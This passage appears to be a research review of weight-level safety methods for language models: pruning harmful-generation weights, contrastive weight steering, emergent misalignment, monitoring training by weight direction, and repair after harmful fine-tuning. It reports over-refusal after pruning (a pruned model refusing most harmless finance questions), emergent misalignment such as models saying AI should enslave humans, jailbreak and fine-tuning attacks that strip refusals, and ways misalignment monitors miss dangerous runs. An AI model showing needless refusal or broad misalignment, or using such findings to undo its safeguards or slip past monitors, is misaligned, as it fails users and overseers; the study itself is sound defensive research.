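Orgad and colleagues found that pruning for any single type of harm substantially reduced harmful answers of every other type they tested. They split the pruning data by type of harm, chose weights using one type, and tested the pruned model only on a second type. They removed examples that belonged to both types, such as a request for malware that steals personal data, which counts as both malware and a privacy violation. The result suggests that B-TAP picks up more than the vocabulary of particular crimes, since otherwise pruning for malware should not reduce hate speech.

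They also compared the selected weights directly, using Jaccard similarity, the number of weights two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Sets for two types of harm overlapped consistently more than a harm set and a set for answering trivia questions, whose overlap was close to zero. (Refusal weights seem to be different, since Li and colleagues found little overlap between the sets that different datasets select.)

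This is good evidence that the selected weights are not just a collection of separate sets for separate topics. It is weaker evidence about what the shared weights do, because all the examples are answers to requests that the model has learned to refuse, written by the same model in the same altered state. The shared weights could support harmful content, or they could support continuing with answers that the model would normally decline to give. A test on harmful requests that safety training never covered might distinguish these possibilities.

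Orgad and colleagues have become more cautious about claiming a single mechanism. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, used compression into shared weights to explain emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. The current version drops "unified" from the title and reports that pruning the harmful-generation weights reduces emergent misalignment only occasionally.

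#### Why factual knowledge could not be separated

To test whether B-TAP can isolate any ability, not just harmful generation, Orgad and colleagues selected weights that support correct answers to 1,000 trivia questions and pruned them in the same way. On all three models, harmful answers deteriorated at roughly the same rate as factual accuracy. Pruning the weights that support harmful answers, by contrast, could remove most of the harmfulness before accuracy fell much. They conclude that the separability comes from harmful generation itself, not from the method.

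But this comparison is biased towards that conclusion. A harmful answer needs facts, and StrongREJECT rewards specific information, so a model that has lost its facts must score lower. Answering trivia doesn't require any ability to help with harmful tasks, so the asymmetry would appear even if harmful generation had no special place in the weights. A fairer comparison would use a narrow, harmless ability of about the same breadth, such as writing recipes or giving legal information. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that other abilities may also be separable, and they removed some of them by pruning, including refusal, with little effect on trivia accuracy.

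### Alignment training seems to create the separation

Whether pruning can remove harmful answers without much damage to other abilities depends on how the model was trained. Orgad and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. For each one, they tried many values of p and q and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness with only a limited loss of TriviaQA accuracy. The table adds other models for comparison. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal weights only from models trained to follow instructions, so the last two columns are empty for the others.

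| | Reduction under one jailbreak, accuracy loss up to 5 points (%) | Refusal weights also removed, up to 5 points (%) | Refusal weights also removed, up to 10 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, after pretraining | 37.1 | | |
| OLMo-3-7B, after mid-training | 46.4 | | |
| OLMo-3-7B, after long-context training | 70.4 | | |
| OLMo-3-7B, after SFT | 82.4 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, after DPO | 98.0 | 83.1 | 94.1 |
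| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 72.8 | 95.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 47.5 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.2 | 82.3 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 93.5 | | |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3 | 95.2 | 96.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, base | 18.3 | | |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 65.5 | 12.2 | 39.7 |

The SFT checkpoint looks fairly separable only while its refusal weights are in place. Removing them cuts the reduction in harmful answers by more than half. Pruning this checkpoint had mostly strengthened refusal, which rose from 46% to 96% of responses. From DPO onwards, most of the reduction remains without refusal. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, behaves like the SFT checkpoint or worse.

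With refusal removed, the unpruned SFT checkpoint scores 0.60 for harmfulness and the unpruned DPO checkpoint 0.64, so the DPO model is just as able to give harmful answers. This is evidence against the explanation that DPO simply leaves the ability to give harmful answers so fragile that any small damage to the model disrupts it.

Orgad and colleagues suggest that training first installs a refusal mechanism and then gathers the components that harmful answers depend on into a small set of weights. They don't claim that DPO is the cause, because the DPO checkpoint has also had more training than the SFT checkpoint. The ten-point allowance is also generous, since OLMo answers only 43% to 45% of the trivia questions correctly to begin with. With a five-point allowance, the jump from SFT to DPO is smaller but still clear.

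The Qwen base models, however, separate almost as well as the aligned versions. Orgad and colleagues note that these base models already refuse or warn quite often, which suggests that their pretraining data contained examples of aligned behaviour. But by the same keyword count, 48% of the 14B Qwen base model's responses contain a refusal or warning, against 45% for OLMo after mid-training, while the reductions are 93.5% for Qwen and 46.4% for OLMo. The frequency of refusals and warnings is therefore not enough to explain separability, although the models do differ after pruning, when refusals and warnings increase in Qwen and decrease in OLMo.

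This result can be consistent with the earlier finding that DPO hardly changes the weights. Many tiny changes could alter which weights a harmful answer depends on most, even if no single weight moves far. Comparing B-TAP's selections before and after DPO would show whether this happens. If so, DPO would help prepare the model for pruning, and the two approaches would work better together than treating them as alternatives suggests.

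Separation also depends on model size. Among Qwen2.5 models, Orgad and colleagues found no separation at 1.5 billion parameters, separation with a considerable loss of utility at 7 billion, and the cleanest separation at 14 and 32 billion. They take this as a sign that separation grows with scale. The trend is less clear above 14 billion, because the 32B model did worse than the 14B model in the hardest jailbreak test and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Both models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

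### Writing, refusing, explaining and recognising

A model that can no longer tell the thief where to sell the painting might still be able to identify the request as harmful. Orgad and colleagues tested four abilities on the same harmful requests: writing a harmful answer, refusing, explaining why the request is harmful, and answering yes or no when asked if it is harmful. For the last test, they added similar but harmless requests. The tests behind the first four rows of the table bypass refusals, because otherwise there would have been little to measure.

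| | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after | Qwen 14B before | Qwen 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (StrongREJECT, 0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognised (%) | 99 | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| Harmless requests recognised (%) | 98 | 68 | 100 | 88 |
| Refuses the harmful request (%) | 85 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
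| Refuses to explain (%) | 50 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Refuses to classify (%) | 2 | 18 | 0 | 91 |

B-TAP nearly eliminates harmful answers, while the models can still explain and recognise harm to a large extent. It is therefore unlikely to have deleted crime-related vocabulary, which a good explanation of a harmful request also needs. But Orgad and colleagues are generous in describing these abilities as largely intact. The pruned Llama classifies nearly a third of the harmless requests as harmful, and the scores for Qwen's explanations fall by more than a point on a scale that spans only four.

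The pruned models do worse in normal use, where nothing bypasses their refusals, and decline almost every request to explain a harm. Orgad and colleagues interpret refusal as a gate in front of the model's other abilities and as its natural fallback when it cannot produce an answer. A content moderator who asked the pruned Qwen whether a message was harmful would usually get a refusal, although the model could have answered correctly.

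Conversely, deleting refusal weights cut Llama's refusals from 85% to 11% but left it able to write harmful answers fluently. Psychologists call it a double dissociation when either of two abilities can be damaged while the other keeps working. This is stronger evidence for two mechanisms than a dissociation in one direction, which might only mean that one ability is more fragile.

Explanation and recognition are less clearly separated. After Orgad and colleagues removed refusal weights from the 14B Qwen with Wei and colleagues' method, the model gave coherent but absurd explanations, such as that a request about pirating software was harmful because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. They could remove recognition from Qwen and leave its other abilities mostly intact, but on Llama, recognition, trivia accuracy and coherence all collapsed. The weights selected for different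 abilities overlap little (Jaccard similarity was below 0.033 for every pair), so abilities can evidently affect one another even when their top-ranked weights are mostly different.

#### A few layers for refusal, many for harmful answers

The weights that support refusal are also concentrated in fewer layers than those that support harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues searched for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning has about the same effect as pruning the whole model. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough. On Llama these were layers 12 to 16 of 32, counting from 1, close to the layers where Lu and colleagues' classifiers best recognised harmful prompts in other models. For harmful answers, pruning had to cover half of Llama's layers, and even half was not enough on either Qwen model.

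This is a problem for any method that edits a single layer to remove harmful content. DINM changes one matrix, and that edit is unlikely to remove harmful generation if it is as widely distributed in the models DINM was tested on.

### Harmless questions and further training

To test for over-refusal, Orgad and colleagues generated legitimate questions about financial advice, a field where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. The unpruned Llama refused 2.3% of these questions and gave a long answer to 86.4%. After pruning, it refused 70.1% and gave a long answer to 12.1%. The Qwen models usually still answered, but the share of responses that began with an apology rose from zero to 73.0% for the 14B version and 45.9% for the 32B version.

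For Llama, this is a severe case of over-refusal, and it did not show up in the average scores on standard tasks. Orgad and colleagues see it as further evidence that the selected weights are closely tied to subjects the model has learned to refuse. That fits the OLMo results, and it also means that B-TAP's effects depend on what the developer's safety training taught the model to refuse. If that training made a model cautious about money, B-TAP will probably remove some of its ability to discuss the subject.

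Pruning also gives only limited protection against later training. Orgad and colleagues found that fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to write harmful answers. The restored answers were often less useful than they looked. Asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama gave a detailed specification after the same training, while the pruned one only named the tool and described its purpose in a sentence. StrongREJECT scored the two answers 0.95 and 0.81, which greatly understates how much they differed. A second judge rated each answer's usefulness to a malicious user from 1 to 10. It gave the unpruned models a median of 9 and gave the pruned models low marks more often.

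Even fine-tuning on harmless data undoes part of the effect of pruning. Orgad and colleagues report that it raises harmfulness much less in pruned models than in unpruned ones. On Llama, the score rises by about 0.03 with pruning and 0.27 without it. On the 32B Qwen, however, the score rises by about as much with pruning (from 0.013 to 0.153) as without it (from 0.095 to 0.224), although the pruned model starts lower.

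The deleted weights were never sufficient for harmful answers, and these results show that they are necessary only for the model as it stood when it was pruned. A few dozen training examples can make up for much of the loss. Orgad and colleagues' explanation is that the pruned model still has the facts a harmful answer needs, so training only has to teach it to write them down again.

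## Subtracting two oppositely trained models, and the case of emergent misalignment

B-TAP estimates which weights an existing behaviour depends on. Contrastive weight steering instead trains a behaviour into one copy of a model and the opposite behaviour into another, then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's. Adding a multiple of this difference to a model's weights should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it should weaken it. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger, 2026) introduced the method and tested it on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), misalignment and refusal.

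Subtracting the two models gives a direction across all the weights that training changed, so the method does not find a small region. Because the method relies on fine-tuning, the direction shows how training would change a behaviour. The weights that currently produce the behaviour may be different.

### What the subtraction cancels

The method builds on task vectors, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced. A task vector τ is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights it started from, θ₀. One can add it back at any strength λ:

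new weights = θ₀ + λτ

With λ = 1 this gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the model away from whatever it learned. But τ contains everything the model learned. If every unsafe response in the training data is a numbered list, subtracting τ also discourages numbered lists. Contrastive weight steering uses two fine-tuned copies, θ⁺ and θ⁻:

new weights = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

Suppose a model has two weights, one for format and one for refusing. Training one copy on refusals changes the weights by (3, 1), and training another on compliant answers in the same format changes them by (3, −1). The first task vector mostly changes the format weight. Subtracting the second task vector from it gives (0, 2), which changes only the refusing weight.

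The same thing happens with gradients. If each copy takes one small training step of size η from the same weights, then

θ⁺ − θ⁻ = η [ ∇log p(y⁺) − ∇log p(y⁻) ]

If both responses begin with the same words, those words contribute identical gradients, which cancel in the subtraction. The difference between the two responses' gradients is also the direction of DPO's first step. After that step the methods diverge, because DPO trains one model on both responses, while weight steering trains each copy on only one kind. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that a task vector follows the average gradient early in fine-tuning, so a single gradient step should approximate short training runs fairly well.

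Any difference between the two datasets remains after the subtraction, including differences unrelated to safety. Response length is a likely one, since refusals tend to be short. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely an effect of response length. When lengths were equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

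### Refusal, with one fine-tune and with two

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, tested weight steering as a baseline for their method. For each of five categories of request, they trained two copies of a model on the same harmful prompts, one with stock refusals and the other with stock compliant openings. They then tested the steered model on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives their results for Gemma-3-4B-IT. Each cell shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

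| | Unedited | Trained on refusals only | Weight steering, α = 1 | Weight steering, α = 1.5 | Weight steering, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.4 / 34.8 | 57.0 / 99.8 | 2.2 / 83.6 | 7.8 / 96.0 | 42.0 / 99.2 |
| Hate | 0.4 / 64.6 | 18.6 / 99.6 | 1.0 / 86.4 | 1.4 / 92.4 | 4.2 / 96.8 |
| Health advice | 0.4 / 4.6 | 83.4 / 99.4 | 4.2 / 47.2 | 40.2 / 89.0 | 89.2 / 99.0 |
| Legal advice | 0.4 / 1.0 | 90.8 / 99.2 | 3.2 / 23.8 | 34.4 / 81.8 | 86.4 / 96.6 |
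| Sexual content | 0.4 / 8.0 | 68.6 / 99.6 | 3.6 / 83.0 | 32.2 / 99.0 | 82.0 / 100.0 |

Training on refusals alone made the model refuse most harmless prompts in four of the five categories. This model is equivalent to the original model with a single task vector added at full strength. The contrastive version at α = 1 refuses far fewer harmless prompts and still refuses over 80% of harmful ones on crime, hate and sexual content. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the contrastive version, because Kasliwal and colleagues tried several strengths for it but only one for the refusal-trained model. The refusal-trained model's task vector can also be scaled, although they say that model has no strength to adjust.

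Simple cancellation doesn't fully explain the result either. In the two-weight example, the subtraction doubles the push towards refusing, so the steered model should refuse more harmless prompts, but it refuses fewer. Perhaps both copies learned to give a stock opening whatever the prompt was about, and the subtraction removed that, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Choosing the strength, α, is a serious practical problem. Raising α from 1 to 1.5 increased refusals of harmless health prompts from 4.2% to 40.2%. A developer would have to tune α for each category and check for refusals of harmless prompts each time.

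#### Restricting the direction to a region

Kasliwal and colleagues combine weight steering with localisation. They score parts of the MLP value matrices by how strongly they affect the choice between refusing and complying, then train only the top-scoring parts, less than 5% of the model's weights, in both copies of the model. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 83.6% of harmful crime prompts and 2.6% of harmless ones. With weight steering on the whole value matrices, it refused 86.0% and 15.4%.

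On Gemma-3-4B-IT, the advantage over steering all the weights is doubtful. Kasliwal and colleagues chose a strength for each category when testing their own method, but reported full weight steering at α = 1.5 for every category. With full steering at α = 1, the model refused 83.0% of harmful prompts about sexual content and 3.6% of harmless ones, compared with 74.2% and 3.2% for the restricted version. Their control, which trains the lowest-scoring parts instead, also did surprisingly well on this model. Its refusal rate came within four points of that for the selected parts on harmful prompts about hate and sexual content, with no more refusals of harmless ones. On Llama, training the lowest-scoring parts did much worse, by about 20 points on average, but it also led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts at the same strength, so a higher strength might have narrowed the gap.

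The location of the selected parts is also puzzling. In Llama they are concentrated in the first few layers and the last one, whereas Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from the same model by pruning five layers near the middle. The two methods measure different things, but at least one of them probably does not show where refusal is located.

### Changing weights or steering hidden states

The usual alternative is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state while the model runs. The vector often comes from the average difference between two groups of responses or prompts, so it uses the same kind of contrast without any fine-tuning. A weight change ΔW instead adds ΔW·h to a layer's output, where h is the layer's input, so the size and direction of the added vector depend on the prompt. *First-Order Steering* (2026) shows that one can convert a weight change into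 steering vectors, but only approximately.

This difference probably explains why activation steering does badly on harmless prompts. In tests by Kasliwal and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B-IT with activation steering refused 90.2% of harmful crime prompts but also 68.0% of harmless ones. With weight steering, it refused 96.0% of the harmful prompts and 7.8% of the harmless ones. A gated variant of activation steering, which adds the vector only if the prompt looks harmful, did about as well as the restricted weight edit on crime prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was unreliable elsewhere, and a smaller Llama model using it refused nearly half the harmless crime prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness: on many inputs, the standard contrastive vector pushes behaviour the wrong way.

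Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) test the subtraction itself more cleanly in *Constitutional adapters*. They first trained LoRA modules and steering vectors on refused harmful requests versus successful jailbreaks, and found that these generalised poorly to new jailbreaks, which weakens the case for the safe/unsafe contrast that most localisation methods rely on. They then trained one small LoRA on about 18,000 synthetic documents, stories and advice that follow Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, and another on similar documents based on a handbook about careful work. Neither set contained harmful requests. Subtracting the second LoRA from the first should cancel the tone and format of synthetic documents and leave the values.

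The values-trained modules raised the share of multi-turn jailbreaks that Qwen3.5-4B resisted by about 15 percentage points. Subtracting the oppositely trained modules from them raised it by about 30 points, which was more than three times as effective as steering along a refusal direction. The subtraction also almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in simulated office tasks. The effects were smaller and more variable on three other model families.

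Part of this gain may come from the model refusing more often in general, rather than from cancelled tone and format. The control LoRA alone made the model less resistant to jailbreaks and less likely to refuse harmless prompts, so subtracting it pushes the model towards refusing. The difference LoRA raised refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 points and lowered scores on coding and tool use. But extra refusal cannot explain the whole gain, because the difference LoRA still resisted these attacks better than refusal steering did when the two were matched on how often the model complied with harmless requests.

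A harmful behaviour can also share weights with a useful one, whichever opposite behaviour is chosen for the subtraction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) selected 1,000 weights that support sycophancy and 1,000 that support changing an answer when a reliable source contradicts it. About a third appeared in both sets, compared with 70% to 85% when the sycophancy selection was repeated with fresh samples. Steering a model strongly away from agreeing with its user may therefore also make it worse at accepting corrections. The same overlap would be a problem if one instead retrained only a few neurons, as *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) does for sycophancy.

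### Emergent misalignment

Misalignment is the most unusual test case because it can appear without anyone training for it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with none before training. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and much lower for weaker models.

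Insecure code alone is not enough to cause broad misalignment. The misalignment did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind the answers. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports also produces broad misalignment.

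A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that training can reach this narrow solution with an added KL penalty. Without the penalty, training favours general misalignment, which achieves a lower loss and is more robust to small disturbances.

### Monitoring training by weight direction

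Fierro and Roger found that fine-tuning which causes emergent misalignment moves the weights towards an "evil" direction, obtained by contrastive weight steering. A developer could use this as an alarm by comparing the weight change Δθ from any training run with the evil direction d:

similarity = (Δθ · d) / (‖Δθ‖ ‖d‖)

The check requires no prompts, so it might reveal a rare behaviour that a test set would miss. But it depends on knowing reliably what normal training looks like, and the evidence on that is less encouraging.

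*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how closely the first training step on different datasets aligns with a direction towards broadly misaligned answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The cosine similarity was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0233 for harmless chat, compared with about 0.000003 for a random direction. A detector that used the random direction as its baseline would therefore flag harmless chat as well as insecure code. Insecure code scored about 7% higher than the same code presented as teaching material. Nadaf's target direction is a gradient rather than a difference between two trained models, and subtracting the models might remove the part that all ordinary text shares. Even so, a detector based on that difference would need testing on many harmless training runs.

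The training method also affects how much misalignment emerges. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With LoRA, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. They also compared the shift in hidden states with a misalignment direction. In the instruction-tuned model, the similarity ranged from +0.17 for the smallest LoRA to −0.10 for full fine-tuning, which matches the behaviour. On a second probe, full fine-tuning was still lowest but every value was negative, so an alarm set at zero, which would have worked on the first probe, would have detected nothing.

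Watching several directions may be more reliable. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used seven directions in the hidden states of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across 468 checkpoints, the monitors missed 1.8% of dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. On a further dataset, harmless training also caused a large shift, but the pattern across the seven directions still separated it from dangerous training. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes its directions from the main singular vectors of the weight change, so none has to be chosen in advance. It flags prompts whose hidden states line up with these vectors, which can expose new behaviours nobody thought to look for.

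### Pruning before the narrow training

Orgad and colleagues used B-TAP to ask whether emergent misalignment also depends on a small set of weights. They used the same three models as in their main experiments, and three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on one kind of bad advice and collect its answers to prompts from that domain.
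2. Score the weights on those answers, and select those that support them but matter little for ordinary ones.
3. Set the selected weights to zero in a model that has not had the bad training.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on bad advice and ask it open-ended questions.

They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the training domain, so reckless medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice did not count.

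Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment in all three domains on every model. Deleting random weights of similar size did not. Pruning weights selected with data from one domain often protected against emergent misalignment from training on another, and the sets selected for the three domains overlapped more with one another than with a set selected for trivia questions. Pruning mostly preserved utility, although pruning with the sports data significantly lowered the 14B Qwen model's coding scores.

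The pruned models still learned the bad advice. A judge rated how strongly the models' answers showed the trained behaviour, on the same prompts used to select the weights, and pruned and unpruned models scored almost the same. So pruning did not simply make the models harder to train. It may have made the general solution that Soligo and colleagues describe harder to learn, so that the narrow one became the easier way to fit the data.

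Preserving the narrow behaviour is valuable as evidence about the mechanism, even though nobody wants a model that gives bad medical advice. Nadaf used a more effective intervention, removing a low-dimensional "persona" subspace from the hidden states throughout training on the 14B Qwen. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model did not learn the narrow behaviour either, so this result does not provide the same evidence. Removing the same subspace from the weight updates had no effect, and three attempts to edit the weights after training left the misaligned tendency in place. Orgad and colleagues pruned before training, so these failures don't contradict their result, but they give reason to doubt that similar pruning would fix a model that is already misaligned.

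A direction can also be just one of several causes of misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to about 28%. On the 7B version, they rose from about 24% to about 50%. The models evidently learned to fit the data in another way, which made them more misaligned.

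### Two kinds of bad behaviour

Orgad and colleagues also pruned the harmful-generation weights before training on bad advice. This only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, and by much less than pruning the weights selected for emergent misalignment. Part of the gap could be due to how many weights were deleted, because the selection for emergent misalignment used looser settings on the Qwen models. On Llama, however, the settings for sports and finance were the same as those for harmful answers.

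Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually still refuse explicit harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing comply with such requests but do not become broadly misaligned. A plausible explanation is that the two behaviours differ in where the harmful aim comes from. A model that tells a thief where to sell a stolen painting is only going along with the user's aim, whereas a model that suggests a crime to someone who merely said they were bored has to supply the aim itself.

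The evidence that the two behaviours depend on different weights is still somewhat indirect. Orgad and colleagues compared the weights for emergent misalignment across domains and with those for trivia, but the natural test would be to measure how much the emergent misalignment weights overlap with the weights for harmful generation. The occasional reductions also suggest the separation is incomplete.

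If it largely holds, there is no single "harmful" region, and contrasting refusals with harmful answers will locate only the weights for compliance. A developer who prunes those weights and tests the model only with harmful requests could report excellent results even though the model remains just as vulnerable to emergent misalignment. Compliance and emergent misalignment therefore need separate contrasts and tests, and the test for emergent misalignment has to include further training because the behaviour appears only after that training.

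## Repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning (Antidote and its successors)

Orgad and colleagues pruned models before harmful fine-tuning, and 30 harmful examples were enough to undo much of the pruning's effect. Antidote prunes after fine-tuning instead. This suits a company that fine-tunes its model on a customer's data and runs the result on its own servers, because the company can make the last change to the weights.

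### How a customised model becomes unsafe

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer intends no harm. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, code and legal texts, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused fewer harmful requests than before. The size of the loss was hard to predict. Training on code lowered the average refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 78.1% to 13.6%, but that of Qwen3-4B by only 0.3 points. Deliberate damage needs few examples, since ten to a hundred harmful ones can remove a model's refusals, according to *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026).

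After harmful fine-tuning, a model can apparently still recognise harmful requests. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), three models complied with over 96% of harmful cybersecurity requests after training on 300 harmful examples. Yet simple classifiers trained on their late hidden states still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. Repair may therefore only need to restore the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

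A provider can defend against harmful fine-tuning at three points. During alignment, Vaccine trains the model to refuse while perturbing its hidden states, so that the refusals are more likely to survive later changes. During fine-tuning, Lisa alternates between the customer's examples and safe responses to harmful requests, with a penalty that limits how far the weights move between the two. After fine-tuning, the provider can repair the model.

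Alignment-stage defences cost less because the provider pays for them only once, as *Antibody* (2026) points out. According to *TamperBench* (2026), they are also the only defences a provider can enforce on openly released weights. Repair does not change the customer's training, and it avoids repeating the full alignment process for every customised model, which *TRACE* (2026) considers too expensive.

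### Scoring weights on harmful examples alone

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, start from the idea that a damaged model contains harmful parameters, and that removing them restores safe behaviour however they came about. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect harmful requests with harmful answers (2,000 in the main experiments, none of them from the customer's data).
2. Run the fine-tuned model over them and score every weight.
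3. Select the highest-scoring share α of the weights, called the harmful mask.
4. Set those weights to zero and deploy the model.

The score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking models:

score of wⱼ = average over the examples of |wⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Xⱼ is the list of values that the weight multiplies as the model reads an example, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the length of that list as a vector. A weight of 0.5 whose inputs have length 4 scores 2, while a weight of −0.8 whose inputs have length 1 scores 0.8. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights because the model can do without them, whereas Antidote removes the highest-scoring ones. Antidote needs no gradients, and in the default setting the repair took 0.04 hours, compared with 1.7 hours for alignment and fine-tuning.

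The main setting is the mask ratio α. The paper gives a default of 0.2, but its default results match those it lists for 0.1. It uses 0.05 for mathematics problems. All of these are far larger than B-TAP's maximum of 0.001% of weights. When the task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative, raising α from 0.1 to 0.15 reduced unsafe responses from 64.6% to 58.9% and accuracy from 93.35% to 91.06%. Raising it to 0.25 reduced unsafe responses only a little further, to 57.0%, but lowered accuracy to 80.05%.

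Antidote chooses weights without comparing harmful answers to safe or harmless ones. Its score measures only how strongly a weight contributes to its layer's output, not whether the weight makes the harmful answer more or less probable. Without B-TAP's second scoring on ordinary answers, the mask can easily include weights needed for grammar or the skill the customer paid for.

Huang and colleagues' checks suggest that the mask is not very specific to harm. When they computed the scores on the customer's harmless task data instead of harmful examples, unsafe responses rose only from 67.35% to 68.48% on average. Undefended models gave unsafe responses about 79% of the time in the main experiments with the same shares of harmful data. If that baseline applies here, using harmless data achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction achieved with harmful examples. In another check, ranking weights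 by size alone, with no data, gave 72.1% unsafe responses, compared with 69.3% when they used 1,000 harmful examples.

So most of the benefit seems to come from disturbing large or heavily used weights, regardless of the text used to find them. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present purely random changes to a fine-tuned model as a simple remedy, which also makes it doubtful that Antidote has located a harmful region. Perhaps recently learned compliance is more fragile than the rest of the model. A useful control would be to prune random weights until task accuracy falls by the same amount, then compare safety.

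### Does it matter how the damage arose?

Huang and colleagues' main argument for repair is that the other defences depend on how the customer trains. To test this, they aligned Llama2-7B with SFT on 5,000 safe examples, then fine-tuned it at five learning rates on grade-school mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. Each cell shows the percentage of unsafe responses to harmful requests, then the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

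| Learning rate | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 52.8 / 4.3 | 70.3 / 14.0 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 79.8 / 23.3 |
| Vaccine | 46.5 / 1.8 | 66.0 / 10.9 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 77.5 / 25.8 |
| Lisa | 52.3 / 4.0 | 55.0 / 5.7 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 77.3 / 24.7 |
| Antidote | 53.5 / 4.1 | 61.8 / 11.2 | 65.6 / 17.5 | 65.3 / 16.1 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

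Vaccine has almost no effect once the learning rate is high enough for the model to learn the task well. Lisa protects the model at low learning rates, where the model learns little mathematics, but loses most of its effect at high ones. Antidote's safety score varies much less with the learning rate. Lisa's results are also more sensitive than Antidote's to the number of epochs (passes through the training data). Between 5 and 40 epochs, unsafe responses rose from 54.8% to 75.0% with Lisa and fell slightly with Antidote, from 66.8% to 63.6%.

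Later work supports the criticism of alignment-stage defences. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six such defences, including Vaccine, on four models by training the defended models on harmful examples for three epochs. All 72 defended runs made the model more harmful, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model. They assume, however, that the attacker holds the weights. Repair would not help then either, because nobody could make the attacker apply it.

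Antidote's stability comes with lower task accuracy. The paper's text reports an average loss of 0.38 points across learning rates, but the figures in its table give 3.46 points, a fifth of the undefended models' accuracy. Across numbers of epochs, the loss averages 7.7 points, or about a third. Antidote still balances safety and accuracy slightly better than Lisa on this task. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, it gives 65.3% unsafe responses and solves 16.1% of the problems, while Lisa's closest result is 64.4% and 13.6%.

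The repaired models also still give unsafe responses to about two-thirds of harmful requests. This is partly because the original alignment probably failed about half the time. Even at the lowest learning rate, which barely changes the model, the undefended version gives 52.8% unsafe responses. The improvement from pruning does not seem to come from garbled text, which was a problem with DINM. After fine-tuning on general instructions, pruning cut unsafe responses from 73.8% to 60.5%, while the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's fell only from 43.27% to 41.83%.

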